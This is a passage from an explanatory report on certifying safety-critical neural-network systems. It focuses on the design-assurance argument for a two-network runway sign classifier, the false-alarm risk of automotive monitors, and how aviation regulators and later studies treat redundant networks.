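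The two missed failures illustrate this limit. In both, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that forbids labelling a real pedestrian as a statue. But a monitor could apply this rule on the road only if the object had already been identified as a pedestrian, which is the network's task.

Yang and Wang also argue for a route to certification under ISO 26262, but they haven't tried it with an assessor. They would pair a network that performs an ASIL D function with a monitor verified to a lower level, such as ASIL B. This doesn't fit the standard's decomposition rule, under which a monitor at ASIL B would need a network at ASIL B as well. The rule also requires the monitor to meet the original safety requirement on its own, and a monitor that checks only for steady confidence scores can't do that.

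The aviation rule assigns the higher level to the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby cite guidance under which a Level C main channel and a Level A monitor can together form a Level A system. This division suits a neural network better, although Level C is still one level stricter than Dmitriev and colleagues consider feasible for a network on its own.

### Unnecessary stops

A checker can also intervene when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby include this in a formula for the total risk per hour:

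risk ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + G × P₂)

The first part covers missed failures. F is the network's rate of dangerous failures, P₁ is the probability that the checker is imperfect at catching them, and c₁ is the harm from each missed failure. The second part covers false alarms. P₂ is the probability that the checker can raise false alarms, G is how often it would raise them if it can, and c₂ is the harm from each one. M₁ and M₂ cover failures of shared parts, such as sensors.

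F doesn't appear in the second part, so a better network doesn't reduce false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby think a P₁ of one in 1,000 would already reduce the risk considerably, but P₂ may have to be as low as one in a million if false alarms are dangerous. P₂ can be higher if tests show that false alarms are rare or if the response to them is mild, so a warning light for the pilot is much easier to justify than an automatic reset.

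Emergency braking is a harsh response, and a car's checker has many opportunities to trigger it by mistake. At 30 frames a second, it makes 108,000 decisions an hour. If one decision in a million is a false alarm, the car brakes for no reason about once every nine hours. Yang and Wang's monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but they calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% of runs.

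A simple check for pedestrians would probably do worse. A lidar rule that brakes for any object in the car's path would protect pedestrians already there, but it would also stop the car for a drifting plastic bag or an overhanging branch. Ignoring small objects would reduce these stops but could make the car miss a child. The rule also can't distinguish a post at the kerb from a person about to step into the road.

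### When an ensemble is still needed

A simple checker works best when a sensor can measure the danger directly, for example as distance, height or speed. Assessors have decades of experience with the kind of evidence that supports such a checker, so developers should usually prefer it to a second network.

An ensemble may be the only option when safety depends on what something looks like. A lidar can't read the number on a speed-limit sign, and checking the network's output against a list of legal limits won't catch it confusing a 60 with an 80, since both are valid. A map can supply the usual limit but not a temporary one at roadworks. The case for an ensemble is also stronger when the system has no safe state, because a checker that can only stop a function is of little use there.

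Many vehicles will need both, with lidar checking for obstacles and two networks reading signs. A simple rule can also check the networks' agreed reading. In the earlier example, two sign readers pass on 30 identical wrong readings in 10,000. A map rule that catches 90% of a single network's errors may catch fewer of these, because the signs that both networks misread may often be temporary ones that are missing from the map. If the rule catches only half of the 30, 15 remain, rather than the three that would remain at 90%. The developer has to run the rule on the same test signs and count the wrong readings that get past both networks and the rule.

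An ensemble can also serve as the main channel, with a possibly perfect checker as the second. The developer can then test the ensemble as a single component. Suppose adding a second network reduces the main channel's failures from ten to three in 10,000, and the checker has the same 1% chance of being imperfect. The product of the two probabilities falls from ten in a million to three in a million. But if C is ten in a million, the total falls only from about 20 in a million to 13. The second network may therefore strengthen the safety claim less than work on the faults that could defeat both channels.

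## A worked certification argument: two networks that read runway signs

A lidar can't check a network that reads airport signs, because safety depends on what the signs look like. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center built two networks for this task. They develop each network only to DAL D but argue that the pair can support a function at DAL C, the level for failures with a major effect. The system is hypothetical, but they built a prototype to try out the certification argument.

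### One sign reader at three levels

Pilots taxiing at a busy airport follow red signs, which give mandatory instructions such as where to stop before a runway, and yellow signs, which give information such as directions. The Runway Sign Classifier looks for both kinds in images from a forward-facing camera. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, had earlier defined three versions of it:

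| Version | What it does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Flight bag | Tells the pilot about signs, while the pilot keeps watching for them | D |
| Safety monitor | Warns the crew and can brake, for example if the aircraft is about to pass a holding position without permission | C |
| Autonomy | Supplies sign information to a system that taxis the aircraft by itself | B or A, depending on the aircraft |

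The earlier study built the flight bag version with a single network and argued that it could meet all the objectives required for Level D. The 2023 study covers the safety monitor version. If the crew ignores a warning, the system brakes, but the pilot can override it or switch it off.

### Two dissimilar networks and a monitor

ARP4754 lets engineers develop two independent parts one level below the function they serve. In *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (2022), the group had proposed combining such an architecture with extra verification methods for machine learning. The 2023 study turns the architecture into eight requirements:

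- Two dissimilar networks detect signs independently.
- A safety monitor compares their outputs and withholds the result if they differ by more than a set tolerance.
- The networks have different architectures.
- The developers train and test them on independent datasets.
- Their software uses different programming languages.
- They run on dissimilar electronic hardware.
- Different people develop them.
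- Different people or groups verify them.

For the first network, the group reused the one from the flight bag version. A different team member built the second.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them |
| Backbone | DarkNet-19, with 19 layers | ResNet50, with 50 layers |
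| Software | MATLAB | Python and PyTorch |
| Training images | FlightGear flight simulator | X-Plane flight simulator |

Dmitriev and colleagues kept the two sets of images in separate repositories so that no image could get from one set into the other. The requirements for dissimilar hardware and separate verifiers remain plans, though, because the group doesn't describe either one and tested the trained models without installing them on aircraft computers.

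### A threshold chosen for availability

The monitor forwards the first network's output if both networks report the same class of sign and their boxes overlap with an intersection over union of at least 0.32. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. The group chose this threshold by measuring how the overlap varied when both networks ran on the FlightGear test images, aiming to keep availability above 95%.

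A threshold of 0.32 is lenient. One of the first network's standard box sizes is 40 pixels wide and 15 high. Two of these boxes can be offset horizontally by 20 pixels, half their width, and still match. In the tests of the single network, the group had counted a detection as correct only if its overlap with the true box was more than 0.5.

The published statistics also contain an error. Dmitriev and colleagues fitted a beta distribution with parameters 5.88 and 3.01 to the overlaps, and give its mean as 0.66 and its standard deviation as 0.54. The mean is right, but the standard deviation should be

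√(5.88 × 3.01 / (8.89² × 9.89)) ≈ 0.15

Values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.66 can't have a standard deviation above 0.47, so 0.54 is impossible. On the fitted curve, about 1.8% of overlaps fall below 0.32. The group could have raised the threshold to about 0.39 and still kept 95% of the matches. Raising it to 0.5 would have withheld about 15% of them.

More importantly, the group didn't report how many wrong outputs the threshold stops. The shape of the distribution only describes how differently the two networks draw boxes, but the group treats it as a sign that the networks are dissimilar. Two networks can draw quite different boxes around a sign and still assign it the same wrong class.

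### Objectives that rest on the architecture

The certification argument is a table of 23 objectives from DO-178C and its supplement on model-based development, DO-331. These are the objectives that Level C adds to Level D. The table leaves out the objectives for source code, planning and quality assurance, because the group considers them no different for neural networks. The group reports meeting 14 objectives directly, covering four by testing the models instead of the final code, and justifying five by the architecture.

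Of the 14 objectives, five rest on tests of the trained networks and seven on peer review. The other two rest on the existence of the trained models and on a check that the test images cover the requirements. Peer review works well for written requirements and test procedures. It is less convincing for the objective that the software design conforms to standards, because the design is the trained network, and a reviewer can inspect its layout but can't understand its weights.

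The table names the architecture as the justification for only four objectives, not five:

| Objective | Problem for a neural network |
|---|---|
| Identify low-level requirements that go beyond the high-level ones, and report them to the safety assessment | Nobody can pick out such additions in the weights |
| Trace low-level requirements to high-level requirements | Individual weights don't correspond to requirements |
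| Cover the low-level requirements with tests | No relevant measure of coverage exists |
| Execute every statement of the code in tests | The result says little about what the network has learned |

The fifth is probably the objective on data and control coupling, which covers whether the tests have exercised the ways software components affect each other. According to the table, conventional methods could meet it, but the group left it out of the study. The correct count is therefore 14 objectives met, four covered at model level, four justified by the architecture and one not attempted.

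All four objectives in the table help developers find unintended behaviour. The second network doesn't reveal such behaviour in the first, and it protects the aircraft only if the two networks don't share the behaviour. That condition is claim 3 in the earlier claim tree, that the networks rarely fail jointly.

The argument also relies on the architecture to justify the lower level. If an assessor accepts that two Level D networks can serve a Level C function, the networks don't have to meet the Level C objectives, and the 14 that the group met are extra assurance. An assessor who thinks the networks aren't independent enough would reject both the lower level and the justification for the four objectives, so the table provides no fallback.

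### The requirement and the simulated airports

Claim 1, that the requirement and operating domain are right, has little support. The system has to recognise signs with a precision of at least 95%, but Dmitriev and colleagues say they chose the numbers in their system requirements arbitrarily. They also left a formal safety assessment out of the study. They define a network's precision as the share of real signs it detects correctly, so each network may fail on one sign in 20. Both networks would fail on one sign in 400 if their failures were independent, but on one in 20 if they always failed on the same signs. Neither study derives an acceptable rate from the hazard of entering a runway by mistake.

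The images also don't match the requirement. The system must recognise signs up to 75 metres away. The 2023 study keeps this requirement, but its new dataset requirements cover only signs at 10 to 16 metres. An aircraft taxiing at ten metres per second covers 75 metres in 7.5 seconds but 16 metres in 1.6 seconds. The system may take half a second to detect a sign, which at 16 metres would leave 1.1 seconds to warn the crew, wait for a reaction and stop. A safety case for automatic braking would need test results at much longer distances.

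The group also doesn't say whether the networks in the 2023 study have to read signs in rain, snow and fog, although the datasets must include those conditions. The original requirement covers only normal lighting and clear visibility. In the tests of the single network, poor visibility counted as an abnormal condition in which reporting no sign was acceptable. The datasets for the 2023 study don't have to include any images taken at night.

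The group built a useful tool for checking such gaps. It links each written data requirement to the images that satisfy it, and counts them. The published example covers 552 images, of which 228 show fair weather, 108 rain, 96 fog and 48 snow. These add up to 480, so at least 72 images have none of the four weather labels. The requirements also allow 1,296 combinations of airport, weather, time of day, distance, camera height and sideways offset, so 552 images must miss more than half of them. Covering every combination isn't required, but a network that handles fog and dusk separately may still fail when they occur together.

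### What the tests measured

For claim 2, that each network meets its own requirement, the scores are high but the tests are small. The first network detected more than 99% of the signs in a test set that combined simulated and real images. Dmitriev and colleagues had selected 500 simulated images and reserved 150 of them for testing. The second network reached an average precision of 100% on its test images, but they don't say how many there were. Even a perfect score on 150 independent images would be compatible with an error rate of 2%.

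The first network's score is probably too favourable as well. The network was initially less accurate on the test images than on the images used for tuning, so the developers studied the failures, added training images, corrected faulty labels and repeated the test until the network passed. This is a sensible way to improve a network, but the final score partly reflects choices the developers made after seeing earlier test results.

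Only about 50 images were real, taken from cockpit videos on YouTube. The group tested the first network on these images and then used them to train it further, so they can't serve as an independent test of the retrained network. The 2023 study reports no test of the second network on real images. A reader therefore can't tell how either final network would perform at a real airport.

The study reports no joint failure rate, so claim 3 has no direct evidence. The group could easily have measured one, because they had already run both networks on the same FlightGear images to choose the overlap threshold, and the simulator supplies the correct label for each image. They only needed to count how often both networks were wrong and how often they gave the same wrong answer.

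A larger test would also have needed little computing time. The group's image generator produced about 30 labelled images a minute on an ordinary PC. At that rate, 3,000 images take less than two hours, and the 30,000 needed to support a limit of one joint failure in 10,000 take about 17 hours. The developers would have to vary the scenes enough for the images to count as independent, and the result would apply only to simulated airports. But the test would still show whether the second network catches many of the first one's errors, which is the main reason for having a second network.

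There is reason to expect the two networks' errors to overlap substantially. In the driving simulator tests described earlier, a YOLO detector shared many of its errors with a detector of a different design. The runway networks also assign only two classes, mandatory and information. If both misclassify a sign, they must agree, and the monitor passes the wrong class on as long as the boxes match.

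The monitor doesn't compare the text on the signs either. In the single-network design, ordinary character recognition software reads the text after the network finds the sign. Two red signs for different runways belong to the same class, so the networks could agree even if the software mistook one sign for the other.

### When silence is the dangerous failure

The monitor's comparison is simple enough to verify with conventional methods, so the first half of claim 4 should be easy to support. The second half, that the system handles disagreement safely, is a serious problem for this function because the safety monitor version is meant to warn the crew about a sign they may have overlooked. If one network detects a red sign and the other misses it, the monitor withholds the output, and the crew may get no warning.

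Suppose each network misses 1% of red signs, including 0.2% that both miss. A single network would fail to warn the crew at 1% of red signs. The pair would fail at 1.8%, because the system warns only when both networks detect the sign. If it instead warned whenever either network detected the sign, it would fail at 0.2%.

The same comparison works well against unnecessary braking, since both networks would have to report a red sign that isn't there. The design therefore protects mainly against false alarms but misses more signs. That could be the right choice if sudden braking is the greater danger, but the group would need a hazard analysis to show it.

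The system processes at least ten images a second, so if the networks disagree on a sign in one frame, they may agree in the next and produce a warning. This helps if the disagreements are brief. But Dmitriev and colleagues evaluate overlaps on individual images and don't report how often the monitor would withhold its output for the whole approach to a sign.

A better response might be to tell the crew that the networks disagree and let them look for the sign themselves. The monitor already produces the signal for this when it marks an output as invalid. It produces no signal when both networks miss a sign, because their outputs then match.

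### What the two networks still share

The different frameworks, architectures and simulators make this pair more diverse than two networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Using a second simulator is probably the strongest measure, since a flaw in how FlightGear draws signs is unlikely to appear in X-Plane too. The difference between simulated and real images still affects both networks.

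Both datasets also follow the same written requirements. They contain signs from the same three American airports, at the same short distances and in the same four types of weather. If the requirements omit something, such as night or a damaged sign, both datasets are likely to omit it. This common origin matters more because the group treats datasets as a form of software requirement, and ARP4754 gives no reduction for shared requirements.

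The camera is another source of common-cause failure. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, examined a similar network for Airbus and found it considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. If the two sign readers have the same weakness, a noisy camera could disable both. They also share the software that prepares the video. The group leaves both the camera and this software out of the study because engineers can certify them conventionally. Certification would show that the camera meets its specification, but not that both networks can cope with the images it produces when it does.

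An assessor should also ask where the networks' starting weights came from. Dmitriev and colleagues don't say whether the two backbones were pretrained on the same public image dataset.

For claim 5, that no shared item defeats the diversity, the study therefore gives a good list of differences but no tests of what the networks still have in common. Claim 6, on operation and retraining, is mostly outside its scope. The group records which version of the images belongs to which network, so it could repeat a test after a change, but it has no plan for monitoring the system in service. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA expects applicants to decide in advance which data to record in operation and to set target values that would show whether their design assumptions still hold.

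### The case for the approach

Aviation engineers have long accepted dissimilar redundancy as a way to lower the assurance level of individual parts, and Dmitriev and colleagues apply that existing rule. Conventional software can receive credit for independent design without a measured joint failure rate. The case for requiring one is stronger for networks, because a conventional program at Level C also comes with traceability and coverage evidence that the networks lack. The second network has to replace that evidence, so its effectiveness matters more.

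The group also limits its claim to medium criticality. A pilot is present, the system works only during taxiing, and an error should have at worst a major effect. The group doesn't claim that the two networks could taxi an aircraft without a pilot.

They are unusually open about the gaps in their argument. The compliance table lists where traceability is practically infeasible and where no coverage measure exists. It also shows that EASA's machine learning guidance has no objectives corresponding to the four that rest on the architecture. A future standard might therefore drop those four and demand other evidence instead. In a talk to the working group writing the new aviation standard, Schumann said that no recognised way to certify machine learning systems existed yet, even at low criticality.

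These are good reasons to treat the study as a useful demonstration of the process. An engineer can follow it from requirements to trained networks and see which objectives cause trouble. The reasons are weaker support for its conclusion that the system attains Level C, because the study lacks a joint test of the one property that justifies the second network.

### Responses from authorities and later research

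Neither EASA nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) appears to have published an assessment of the Runway Sign Classifier by October 2026. EASA's concept paper does address the same kind of design. It advises against assigning lower levels inside a machine-learning constituent, but it allows a safety analysis to assign different levels to separate constituents. The Munich group could present each network as a separate constituent, but the concept paper doesn't say that two Level D constituents can together support a Level C function.

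EASA also asks developers who duplicate a function to confirm that this brings the expected improvement, for example by checking that items required to be independent have uncorrelated errors. That check would expose the main gap in the runway case. Read strictly, though, the requirement may be too demanding, since the earlier experiments suggest that networks with the same task rarely have fully uncorrelated errors. A limit on the joint failure rate would be easier to test and more relevant to safety.

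The rules are still changing. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes the 2025 proposal as a general framework. It says a second proposal is due in 2026 to apply that framework to the regulations for individual parts of aviation.

Other researchers disagree slightly about what the case established. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites it as showing that machine learning is compatible with conventional assurance up to Level C. Katz and colleagues write more cautiously that initial work has discussed certification at Levels D and C. The second description is more accurate, since no authority has accepted the argument.

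The Munich group planned to continue with the fully autonomous version, at Level B or A, but seems not to have published it. *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023), a master's thesis that Dmitriev co-supervised, addresses certification in military aviation instead.

The closest later case is *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), from the engine maker GE Aerospace. It studies a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after landing. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate neural network. The flight management system combines their estimates of the aircraft's position and heading. The FAA sponsored the work, but the report states that it isn't FAA policy.

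Paul and colleagues build their argument on the Overarching Properties rather than trying to lower the level by adding networks. The FAA and NASA are considering this approach as an alternative for software that existing standards don't suit. A developer has to show that the specified behaviour is what the users need (intent), that the product behaves as specified (correctness), and that anything beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). Innocuity concerns the same unrequested behaviour as the four objectives that the Munich group justifies by its architecture.

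Their hazard analysis is also more explicit about joint failure. It lists misleading data from the combined set of cameras and networks as a separate failure condition and classifies it as catastrophic. The Runway Sign Classifier's analysis has no equivalent entry.

However, the report doesn't show that the three channels would fail independently. Its study used one network, trained on nearly 180,000 simulated images from a single camera position on the right wing. On test images taken at night, the network's average squared error was about four to six times as high as in the other conditions. If all three channels used copies of this network, darkness would degrade them together, and the two extra cameras would help little.

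### No certified ensemble so far

As of October 2026, there seems to be no public record in any sector of an authority certifying a product because two or more neural networks check each other. Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases, so an unpublished example may exist. Both runway studies describe hypothetical systems, so neither provides an example.

BMW's three-channel system for motorway traffic jams is the closest example among the designs discussed earlier. It is a precedent for using several networks in a safety function, but not for building a Level C function from two Level D networks, because BMW's engineers could not use the redundancy to lower any channel's integrity level.
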